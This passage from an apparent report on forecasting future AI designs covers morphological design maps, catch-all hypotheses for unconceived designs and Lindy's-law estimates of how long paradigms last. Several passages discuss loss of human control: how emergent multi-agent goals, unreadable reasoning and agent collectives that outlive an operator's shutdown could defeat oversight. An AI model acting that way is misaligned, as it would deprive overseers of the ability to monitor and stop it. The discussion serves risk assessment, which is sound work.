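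This family is therefore defined by who finds the design, while the others are defined by how the design works. An AI researcher could find a new member of any of them. The other families also overlap with each other. For example, a language-model agent that checks its proofs in Lean and works in a team belongs to three of them. The sum over designs requires mutually exclusive cases, so a forecaster who gave each family a weight would count some systems more than once.

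### Combining features instead

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed *general morphological analysis*, a method of combining features, at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. He applied it to aircraft engines and the law of space travel. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) gives examples from about 80 articles, on subjects from engineering to creative writing.

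*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes how to split a complicated subject into dimensions, list a few possible values for each, and then look for the combinations that make sense. Here is an invented map for AI designs, with six dimensions of three values each.

| Dimension | Possible values | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of competence | Human-made data | Own trial and error | A scanned brain |
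| Learning after deployment | None | In notes outside the network | In the network itself |
| Source of goals | Instructions for each task | Fixed before release | Interaction between agents |
| Place of reasoning | Readable text | Internal states | A separate program with explicit rules |
| Unit | One model | One model with tools | A collective |
| Resources needed | A small firm's budget | A leading developer's budget | More than any one company can spend |

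Each of the six dimensions has three values, and a design takes one value from each, so there are 3^6 = 729 combinations. Few people would have the patience to judge them all, so the forecaster instead checks which values can go together, two at a time. Six dimensions form 15 pairs, and each pair of dimensions has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 135 checks. As dimensions are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of checks. Ten dimensions of three values would give 59,049 combinations but only 405 checks.

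Now she looks for pairs that cannot occur together:

1. Goals that come from interaction between agents need more than one agent, so they rule out "one model". The other four dimensions can still take any of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sets of values, so this removes 81 combinations and leaves 648.
2. Such goals don't fit "one model with tools" either, if the tools are not agents. That removes another 81 and leaves 567.
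3. A model without tools cannot do its reasoning in a separate program. This pair also occurs in 81 combinations, but 27 of them have gone already, because they include goals from interaction between agents. Crossing it out removes 54 more and leaves 513.
4. A small firm probably couldn't afford to scan and run a brain. Of the 81 combinations with this pair, 57 are still on the map, and removing them leaves 456.

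In the first three cases the values contradict each other by definition. The fourth is an empirical judgement, which cheaper scanning could overturn. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, adds a third kind of reason for excluding a pair, that people think it ought not to happen. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving specialised equipment to rescue services without proper training. This was possible, but they considered it bad policy. A forecaster should leave such pairs on the map, because somebody may build the design anyway.

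Many pairs fall between plainly possible and plainly impossible, so Ritchey uses an intermediate grade for those that are far-fetched or less than ideal. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which applies the method to the far future of human civilisation, grades pairs from 0 to 3. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the final judgements.

The checks also reveal vague wording, and Ritchey calls them a "garbage detector". For example, "tool" might or might not include a store of notes outside the network. If it does, a single model without tools can't keep such notes, and another pair must be ruled out. The counts above treat the store as part of the model.

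Beginners tend to cross out too many pairs. Suppose the forecaster also crosses out the pairing of "learning in the network itself" with a small firm's budget, because scanned brains learn that way and are expensive. The expense comes from the scanned brain, and she has already crossed out its pairing with a small budget. Crossing out this second pair would also remove a cheap language model that keeps learning after release. Ritchey advises asking whether each pair of dimensions constrain each other directly.

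With the finished map, the forecaster can fix one value and see which combinations remain. If goals come from interaction between agents, there are 72, all of them collectives. She may also find a combination that doesn't belong to any well-known family, such as a cheap collective that learns in its own networks and reasons in a rule-based program. Somebody can then ask whether it would work and who might want it.

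About 63 per cent of the combinations remain after these four exclusions. In most of the maps Ritchey has seen, between 1 and 10 per cent remain, but maps of the distant future often keep far more because so little can be ruled out with confidence. More checks would shrink this map further, though probably not to a handful of combinations. We can't infer probabilities from the number that remain, just as we couldn't from the size of the space of possible minds.

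### The dimensions that change a danger estimate

Not every difference between designs matters for every danger. To find out which differences matter for a particular danger, the forecaster can keep five dimensions fixed, change the sixth and see whether her estimate changes.

At least four dimensions seem to matter for loss of human control. If the network keeps learning, the system in use may come to differ from the one that passed the safety tests. Goals given as instructions for a task can expire when the task is done, but goals that emerge from interactions between agents may not be written down anywhere. If the system's reasoning is readable, overseers have something to monitor. If the system is a collective of agents, it may keep running after an operator stops one of them. The resources needed to build a system have much less effect on how it behaves once it is running, but they affect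 how many organisations can build one, and so the chance that somebody builds it carelessly.

Different features of a design matter if the danger is criminals using their own AI system for cyberattacks. The resources needed to build the system matter a great deal, because many more groups could build a design that a small firm can afford. Readable reasoning gives little protection if only the attackers can read it.

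The forecaster can leave a dimension out of the danger estimate if it makes no difference to the danger. If only four of the six dimensions matter for loss of control, she has at most 81 kinds of design to assess instead of 729. She may still need an omitted dimension, such as cost, for the weights. Ritchey has a similar rule for single values, which is to merge two neighbours if they get the same assessment throughout.

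Changing one dimension at a time can mislead when dimensions interact. For example, readable text helps most when one model plans the harmful act. In a collective, each agent's text may look harmless while the damage comes from how their actions combine. The test is therefore worth repeating from several starting points, such as a single model and a collective.

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. Researchers have the monitoring experiments described earlier as evidence about where reasoning takes place. They have much less evidence about goals that arise between agents, and Genewein and colleagues describe the emergence of such goals as poorly understood.

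### Two published maps

Before ChatGPT came out, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied morphological analysis to the future of AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Their map has 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, the AI paradigm, competition between countries, the main type of risk and the strength of international rules. Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They report 47 values in total, but these counts add up to 46.

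They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums to rate each value separately for likelihood and for impact on security and stability. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact, which many people found harder to judge. A sudden jump in AI capability, or "fast takeoff", had the highest impact score, 0.88 out of 1, and a likelihood score of 0.45. A hybrid of the current AI paradigm and a new one scored 0.72 for likelihood, compared with 0.60 for a new paradigm and 0.50 for the current one.

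Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each pair of values, and a clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores. From these they wrote four futures:

| Future | What happens | When advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and a small group of innovators finds a slow route to a new paradigm | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt | About 2042 to 2062 |
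| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General abilities arise from communication between many limited systems | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | The current paradigm makes a sudden leap during an arms race | Before 2042 |

They rated Emergence the least likely and the most serious of the four. Its early date looks less unusual today, and Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may be within reach in a decade or less.

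The likelihood scores are not probabilities, so a forecaster can't use them as weights. The three paradigm scores add up to 1.82 because respondents rated each one separately. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive race towards it 0.55. Averaging gave the pair 0.53, but two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is on its own. The averages can group similar ratings, but they don't test whether two values are compatible, which the pairwise check is meant to do.

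Kilian and colleagues also found that beginners' ratings varied widely, while those of more experienced people were closer together. They attributed the closer agreement to more moderate judgement, but shared assumptions could equally explain it. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that a survey records what people think but not why, so all the answers may be wrong in the same way.

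The map has millions of combinations, but most of its dimensions concern society, timing or safety measures. Arguably only two, capability and paradigm, describe the AI system itself, and together they give 12 combinations. The map has no dimension for whether a system's reasoning is readable or where its goals are stored.

Google DeepMind's map deals with the technology. In the report they published in June 2026 and have since revised, Genewein and colleagues ask how AI could get from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. They drew the map from the research literature and their own analysis, without a survey, and give four pathways:

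- Developers scale up computing power, models and data. It is unclear how much ability each increase would buy.
- A paradigm shift brings new algorithms, whose obstacles are as hard to predict as the shift itself.
- Many AGI agents form a group that is more capable than its members, by design or through markets.
- AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI researchers. Progress might explode or soon level off.

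Forecasters can fit a model to past data only for scaling. For other approaches, the report describes possible obstacles and what might overcome them. For example, the abstraction barrier might keep each system near human level, while a large collective of them could still far exceed it. Running out of good training data would hurt scaling more than the other approaches, unless simulations and the systems' own output could provide enough new data.

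Another obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as they assume, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months (10^1.25 ≈ 18). But experiments would still take time, and a chip factory would still take years to build.

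The report gives no probabilities for the pathways and stresses that several may happen at once, with progress on one helping another. Because the pathways can overlap, they can't go straight into the sum over designs. A forecaster could turn each one into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did a paradigm shift contribute substantially?" Four questions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mutually exclusive cases. In one case, none of the four pathways contributed substantially, which includes the possibility that AI never gets that far.

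### What these maps can miss

Real systems often fit more than one category. GPT-6 Astra reasons partly in text and partly in internal states, and reinforcement learning adds trial and error to what a model has learned from human data. Dimensions describe such mixtures better than families do, because a system can be ordinary in five respects and unusual in one. Within a single row, though, the mapmaker still has to add a value for mixtures or say how much counts as "mainly". Ritchey would use the checks to decide. If a value hides a difference that matters elsewhere on the map, the mapmaker should split it.

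A combination can also pass every pairwise check and still fail as a whole. A leading developer might be able to afford one scanned brain, it can certainly afford a collective, and scanned brains could form a collective. All three pairs pass, yet running thousands of scanned brains together might cost more than any company has. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) reports the same weakness in cross-impact balance analysis, a related method that scores how strongly each value favours or hinders another. *Polyscene* (2026) puts the two methods in one category because both build scenarios by testing combinations for consistency. Someone therefore has to read the surviving combinations as complete designs, or at least those that carry much weight in the forecast.

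A neat table can look complete when it isn't, especially if it shows a total in the millions. Ritchey asks mapmakers to record the reason for every judgement that isn't obvious, so that critics can challenge it. He also warns against using a finer scale than the available knowledge supports. Avin argues that such tools can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for arguing about those futures, though none reliably predicts the future of AI.

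The hardest objection to answer is that the rows come from the categories of the day. The example has a row for where a system reasons because people in 2026 worry about losing readable chains of thought. In 1985, when many AI programs ran on hand-written rules, a mapmaker would probably have included a row for the type of rule and none for the amount of training text.

Ritchey's partial remedy is a value called "None of the above", which he requires whenever a value in one row is incompatible with every value in another. Adding it to all six rows of the example raises the total to 4,096 combinations, of which 3,367 (82 per cent) contain at least one unknown, though that share is not the probability of a surprise. The extra value only allows for unfamiliar answers to questions already on the map, so it doesn't help if the designs of 2040 differ in some respect that nobody has thought to ask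 about.

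## Designs nobody has thought of, and how soon they might arrive

A forecaster whose weights must add up to 1 needs to include an entry for "none of the designs on this list". Philosophers call this the *catch-all hypothesis*. Abner Shimony, a philosopher of science, introduced the idea in 1970 so that scientists could compare the theories they had seriously proposed without assuming that one of them was true.

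The catch-all includes every design that isn't on the forecaster's list, even one that three people in one laboratory are already testing, if the forecaster hasn't heard of it.

### A weight with nothing behind it

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella, using paper strips that she trusts completely. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a kitchen that follows the hygiene rules and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five strips turn positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for a careless one.

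Five positives are therefore more than three million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one. But they would be very unlikely in either, so the inspector begins to suspect that the strips are contaminated, which would have made five positives certain.

Standard Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, cannot represent her change of mind. A hypothesis outside her original list has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. A catch-all hypothesis, "something else is going on", solves this problem by reserving some probability. But the catch-all means only that the listed hypotheses are false, which could involve a saboteur, a mix-up of samples or many other things. Until the inspector thinks of the strips, she can't say how likely five positives are under the catch-all, so she can't calculate how much they should raise its probability.

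The same thing happens with AI. If language models keep improving steadily for two more years, a forecaster can estimate how likely that progress would be if scaled language models were going to lead in 2040, and how likely if world models were. She can't do this for designs she has never conceived, so she doesn't know whether the progress should lower the probability she gives the catch-all.

Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn work out two ways to follow his advice. In the "silent" version, the forecaster makes every statement conditional on her list: if the leading systems of 2040 have one of these designs, the probability of danger is 0.2. This is honest, but a government planning for 2040 also has to plan for the case that the condition excludes. In the "vocal" version, she writes a symbol for each unknown and carries it through the calculation.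 If w is the weight of the catch-all and x is the danger of the designs in it, then

P(D) = (1 − w) × 0.2 + w × x

### How far an unknown design can move the forecast

Suppose the forecaster disregards Shimony's advice about the weight and sets w at 0.3. The known designs contribute 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The unknown ones contribute 0.3 × x, which is 0 if they cannot cause the harm and 0.3 if they are certain to cause it. Her forecast is therefore an interval from 0.14 to 0.44, and its width equals the weight of the catch-all.

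No point in this interval is more probable than another. She would be guessing about machines nobody can describe if she assumed that unknown designs are about as dangerous as known ones, which would give a forecast of 0.2. To narrow the interval, she needs reasons that apply to every design in the catch-all. For example, she might argue that no company would keep running a system that was sure to escape, or that any very capable system carries some risk. If such reasons put x between 0.1 and 0.5, the forecast is between 0.17 and 0.29.

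She may also be unsure of the weight, w. If w could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 and x could be anything, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.60. That is too wide for most decisions, so she has good reason to look for evidence about how often people overlook the possibility that turns out to matter.

### Whether theorists usually miss something

The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for this kind of evidence in the history of science. According to a review by Votsis, his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported about as well as the theories of the day. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, thought that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the offspring. He seems not to have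 considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both inherited the same material from their ancestors.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes Stanford's argument as combining two older ones. One is that the same data can support several theories. The other is that scientists have often accepted theories that later proved false, so they should expect the same of their current ones.

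The main objection is that the past may be a poor guide to the present. A handful of Victorian naturalists could easily miss a possibility that thousands of competing specialists with computers would find. The cases are also hand-picked, and anyone who looks for failures of imagination will find some.

In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016), Moti Mizrahi turns Stanford's argument against Stanford. Philosophers, he says, have regularly failed to think of serious objections to their own views. If a record of missed alternatives is a reason not to believe our best scientific theories, then a record of missed objections is a reason not to believe Stanford's philosophy of science. This is a problem for someone arguing that we shouldn't believe our theories, but a forecaster can accept both records as reasons to reserve some probability for possibilities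 nobody has thought of.

The history of AI gives the forecaster mixed evidence. Researchers were already working on neural networks in the 1950s, so a careful list of designs from 1985 would have included them. Forecasters at the time who expected hand-written rules to win knew about neural networks but gave them too little weight. But the list would not have included the transformer. Whether it missed today's AI therefore depends on how finely it divides designs. An entry as broad as "neural networks" leaves very little in the catch-all, but the forecaster then has to give one danger estimate to machines that differ enormously. A finer list makes the estimates more meaningful but leaves more designs in the catch-all.

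### Making room for a newcomer

Sooner or later, somebody will describe a new design that belongs on the list. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for revising beliefs when this happens. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but couldn't have considered that he might find a continent unknown to Europeans. Under their rule, each old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability to the new one, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

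Suppose a forecaster gives design A a probability of 0.6 and design B 0.4, leaving nothing for designs she hasn't thought of. She then learns of design C and gives it 0.1. A falls to 0.54 and B to 0.36, so A is still 1.5 times as probable as B. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out instead of adding them. If she later ruled out C, ordinary updating would return A to 0.6 and B to 0.4.

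A catch-all can supply C's weight instead. If A has 0.42, B has 0.28 and the catch-all has 0.3, giving C 0.1 reduces the catch-all to 0.2 and leaves A and B unchanged. The philosopher John Earman complained that this leaves less and less for later theories. Two more discoveries of the same size would empty the catch-all. This seems backwards, since three surprises in a row are a good reason to expect a fourth. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by never giving the catch-all a definite weight. A forecaster who does use a number should reconsider it after each surprise instead of just subtracting.

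Karni and Vierø state that their theory, reverse Bayesianism, does not predict the probability of new events. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) quote this statement in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. They show that if the outcomes of different actions are assumed to be statistically independent, this determines how probability spreads over the enlarged set of cases, although somebody still has to supply the probability of the newly discovered outcome.

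Sometimes the ratios should change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents a more general rule for cases where becoming aware of a new possibility also gives information about the old ones. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case where it gives none. Suppose C is a cheap method that lets a network keep learning after release. If the method also works well in world models but not in transformers, its discovery makes world models more promising, so the forecaster shouldn't keep the old ratio between the two.

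Karni and Vierø also discuss discoveries that connect two familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew the disease, but nobody knew that mosquitoes spread it. Similarly, an AI design that has been on the list for years may turn out to cause a harm that nobody had connected with it, so the danger estimates for known designs need some margin too.

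In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. These people's choices can reveal how likely they think a discovery is and how good or bad they expect it to be. For example, a government might pay to keep the power to switch off AI systems of any design, including designs it can't describe. The amount it was willing to pay would show how much it fears unknown designs, but not how dangerous they are.

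### Harms that nobody has listed

So far D has stood for one named harm, such as the escape of an AI system from human control. Unfamiliar designs could also cause harms that have no name, a problem that *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses. An analyst assessing a new medicine may not know how likely it is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how serious it can be. With the most advanced AI, analysts can't even list all the events that need probabilities. Assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen adds to the difficulty. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this mistake the Lucretius problem.

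Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They want to move events out of the last group before those events happen. They take as their example an exercise that the US government runs with insurers. The government asked companies to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning.

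For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent from easily available ingredients, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars on a winter morning, when gloves and a mask attract no attention. A separate group, experienced in pricing insurance, would then estimate the story's probability and the losses. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that the writers and estimators should stay independent. They also argue that details help restrain exaggerated fears, because the estimators can see everything that would have to go right for the attacker.

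The insurers in the Atlanta exercise mainly had to estimate losses assuming the bomb went off. Carpenter and colleagues add the probability, which is much harder to estimate. The probability of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, as it is for any story with so many details. To estimate the probability of nerve-agent attacks in general from this one story, someone has to judge how many similar stories it represents, without counting any attack twice.

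The method could work for designs as well as harms. One team could describe a plausible machine, and engineers and risk analysts could estimate how likely people are to build it and what it might do. This would move designs from the catch-all onto the list, but it wouldn't show how many remain, because a team can run out of ideas while many possible designs are still unlisted.

### How long a paradigm lasts

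The catch-all can be small if the next few years bring no new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander estimates how long the current paradigm will last. He is answering people who argue that language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is too far away to worry about. He disputes that needing a new paradigm makes AGI that distant.

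He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably go on. A simple assumption turns the rule into a formula. Suppose a paradigm is a years old and will last T years altogether. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime, the fraction that has already passed, a/T, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is no more than a/(a + t). So

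P(at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

The median wait is the t at which this probability is 1/2, which is t = a. The probability of survival falls to 3/4 at t = a/3, so the paradigm has a 25 per cent chance of ending by then. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 it is 9 years old. Its median remaining life is 9 years, and there is a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within 3 years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it 16 years old. Its median remaining life is 16 years, and it has a 25 per cent chance of ending within a little over 5 years.

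His figures support his reply. Even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning should give it a one-in-four chance of arriving by about 2031.

The result depends on which past advance is the right comparison. The dates in this table come from Alexander's list of landmarks, and the rest of the table comes from the formula.

| Last advance of the size required | Age in 2026 | 25 per cent chance within | Median wait | Chance by 2040 |
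|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in written steps (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 0.88 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 0.61 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 0.47 |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 0.19 |

A new advance looks imminent if we choose the 2024 landmark and remote if we choose the 1967 one. The 2024 advance, models that reason in written steps, still uses transformers, so another advance of that size need not bring a new paradigm. Lists like this are also made in hindsight. In 2017 the transformer was a method for translating text, and people waiting for an advance as large as deep learning could easily have missed it.

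Lindy's law also assumes that the time since the last advance helps predict the wait for the next. If advances instead arrive at a known constant rate, as radioactive decays do, that time makes no difference. With one transformer-sized advance every nine years on average, the next has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within 2.6 years and a 50 per cent chance within 6.2, which is not far from Alexander's 3 and 9. The two methods differ more on long waits. A constant rate gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait exceeds 12 years, while Lindy's law gives the same chance that it exceeds 27 years.

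A constant rate has to be estimated from the intervals between past designs, and there are very few. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer network, and the transformer came seven years after that. Taking the seven-year gap alone as the average wait gives a median wait of about 5 years, while taking the 43-year gap alone gives about 30.

Alexander thinks the next advance will probably come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but more researchers usually join, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. But the number of AI researchers has lately grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems may soon add to it. His argument is plausible, though more people working on today's paradigm won't necessarily produce its successor.

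### What an older forecast adds

Tom Davidson used a related method in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with data up to 2020. He asked how likely AGI would be by 2036 if one knew only how much effort people had made and that they hadn't succeeded yet.

He began with a rule that the French mathematician Laplace devised for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N failures and no success, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2). If each of the 64 years from the start of AI research in 1956 to 2020 counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or 0.80, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 0.20.

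After N years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 1 + t) that the next t years will also end in failure. Apart from the extra 1, this is Alexander's formula, so the two methods share a weakness that Davidson identified. With N = 0, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which would have been an unreasonable forecast for AGI in 1956.

Davidson therefore chose the first-year chance separately. He looked at *reference classes*, sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. One class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 to 4 per cent, as if the field had already failed for an extra 298 years.

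Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raises the 4 per cent to 8, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15. After combining the versions and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI can't be built, Davidson arrived at 8 per cent and considered anything from 1 to 18 per cent reasonable. He deliberately ignored evidence from what AI systems could do, and a great deal of such evidence has appeared since 2020, so his 8 per cent is of little use as a forecast today.

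His correction is still useful for estimating how long a paradigm will last. Suppose, for illustration, that a new paradigm has a 1 in 10 chance of being displaced in its first year, instead of 1 in 2. The probability that the transformer lasts t more years is then 18/(18 + t). The time by which it has a 25 per cent chance of being displaced rises from 3 years to 6, and the median from 9 to 18. For the 2024 landmark, the median rises from 2 years to 11. When a paradigm is young, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about its first year.

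### Whether language models will suffice

Base rates leave out what researchers know about the current approach. Alexander pictures AI designs as a family tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI splits from the one leading to today's chatbots. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. On Alexander's timetable, the AGI LeCun expects would need an advance about as big as the transformer, and the one Marcus expects would need perhaps one as big as deep learning.

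Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, goes further and argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI. He concludes that the threat comes from current models' limitations, uses and lack of regulation. If he is right, AGI will need a design that differs from today's at a more basic level, and it could take decades to arrive. Alexander, however, thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one.

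Those who expect scaling to suffice can point out that more computing power still produces better models. Genewein and colleagues add the theoretical argument that a network can predict enough varied data very well only if it learns the regularities that produced the data. A good enough predictor, combined with software for planning and making decisions, might then become a general agent. The argument requires a sufficiently expressive network and a training method that finds the right settings. Genewein and colleagues consider it inconclusive and don't rule out that fundamental shortcomings of today's approach will soon become apparent.

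Surveys suggest that most researchers doubt scaling is enough. In one published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The answers don't show how much respondents thought would have to change. Someone who thinks language models only need a better memory could give the same answer as someone who wants to start again without neural networks. The survey was also conducted before the models of 2026 existed.

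Such doubts apply only to today's recipe, and developers are already trying to add what it lacks. Suppose that a transformer in 2032 has permanent memory and keeps learning after release, which Genewein and colleagues would call an "evolution", and that it also plans with a built-in world model. LeCun and his opponents could then both fairly claim to have been right about whether language models were enough. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by asking about features that affect how dangerous a system is, such as whether it keeps learning in use.

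True paradigm shifts are hard to predict, but Genewein and colleagues expect them to come when developers can no longer improve the current approach. Alexander similarly argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm as long as scaling works, and that when it stops working, they will spend a few months trying out existing proposals. If they are right, the chance of a shift depends more on whether progress stalls than on how many years have passed since 2017, and neither Lindy's law nor a constant rate accounts for that.

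Alexander concludes that extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI progress, even if something else eventually replaces them, because the successor will start where they stopped. That may be true for forecasting what AI can do, but not how dangerous it will be, because two systems with equal abilities can differ in whether anyone can read their reasoning or find their goals.

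### From an obscure paper to the leading system

After a new paradigm is discovered, developers still have to scale it up, and people disagree about how long this would take. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander argues that most of those five years went into building bigger models, computers and budgets, all of which now exist. A company willing to invest in a new idea in 2030 could quickly give it as much computing power as it needed. General-purpose software for running large experiments has also improved.

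Sceptics reply that much of this equipment is specialised. Engineers have spent years adapting chips and programs to transformers, and a very different design might run badly on them and hit bottlenecks of its own. Most researchers with unusual ideas also can't afford large experiments, so a good idea may wait a long time for a fair test. The history of language models supports both sides. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model was a research curiosity, and seven years later companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its successors. But even if language models do lead to AGI, they will have taken more than seven years to get there.

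The forecaster can now roughly estimate the probability of the catch-all. She needs the probability that somebody discovers a new paradigm early enough for it to lead by her target date, and the probability that this paradigm isn't on her list. In these examples, she uses Alexander's formula for the transformer and assumes, without much evidence, that her list would miss half of all new paradigms.

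For 2040, a one-year scale-up means the discovery has to come within 13 years, which has a probability of 13/22, or 0.59. The catch-all gets half of that, 0.30. With a five-year scale-up, the discovery has to come within nine years, which has a probability of 0.5, so the catch-all gets 0.25. The dispute about speed makes only a small difference. If the known designs have an average danger of 0.2, the forecast runs from 0.14 to 0.44 with the fast scale-up and from 0.15 to 0.40 with the slow one.

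The speed of scale-up matters much more for 2030. With a scale-up time of one year, the discovery has to come within three years. That has a probability of 0.25, so the catch-all gets about 0.13. With a scale-up time of five years, a design that nobody has conceived by now can't lead in 2030. The only surprises left would be designs that already exist in a little-known paper or company laboratory, which a forecaster can look for.

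## What the brain shows about what can be built

Even if a forecaster's list of possible designs is incomplete, she knows of one general intelligence that already works, the human brain. Some people think that if a kilo and a half of tissue can think, a machine soon will. Others think the brain is so intricate that no machine will match it for a very long time. Both sides are arguing by analogy, and philosophers have a test for such arguments.

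### A test for analogies

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, developed a test for arguments from analogy in the 1960s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, the test uses three lists: the known similarities between two things, their known differences, and the features of the familiar thing that the other might share. The argument's conclusion always comes from the third list. Hesse required a causal link between the similarities and the feature being inferred, and she rejected an analogy if a known difference removed that cause.

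In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis, and in some cases have moons. These similarities leave out most of what life needs. Benjamin Franklin made a stronger argument in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, guessed that pointed metal rods would also attract lightning, and asked for an experiment. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth, so the encyclopedia considers Hesse's requirement of a causal connection too strict, since a strong correlation can sometimes support an analogy instead. Forecasters have no such correlations for machines that nobody has built, so they mostly have to reason from causes.

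Two things can be analogous without being made of similar parts. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding between different elements. But an analogy that works in one range can fail just outside it. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom fitted hydrogen but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, failed for atoms with more than one electron.

### Birds, aircraft and neural networks

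Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from 2021, stages the same quarrel twice, once about flying machines in the late 1800s and once about AI. His optimist about flight expects a working aircraft within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power for their weight. The sceptic replies that birds flap, may respond to tiny eddies between their feathers, and soar for long distances in a way nobody can explain. In Hesse's terms, the two comparisons look like this:

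| | Birds and aircraft, around 1900 | Brains and neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Heavier than air, winged, need power to stay up | Many simple units, with connections that learning strengthens or weakens |
| Known differences | Flapping, feathers, muscle | Probably the learning rule, cell chemistry, the amount of data needed |
| Open | Whether a machine with a bird's power-to-weight ratio can fly | Whether a network with a brain's size and training time can do what a brain does |

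Power-to-weight ratio passes the causal test because a wing gives lift only while it moves through the air, moving it takes power, and a heavier engine needs more lift. Feathers help a bird steer, but a plane can steer with a rudder instead.

Kokotajlo's research assistant collected the power and weight of historical engines, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw the data, which counts in his favour. But figures for many engines are missing, and for most of the steam engines the only weight available was that of a whole locomotive.

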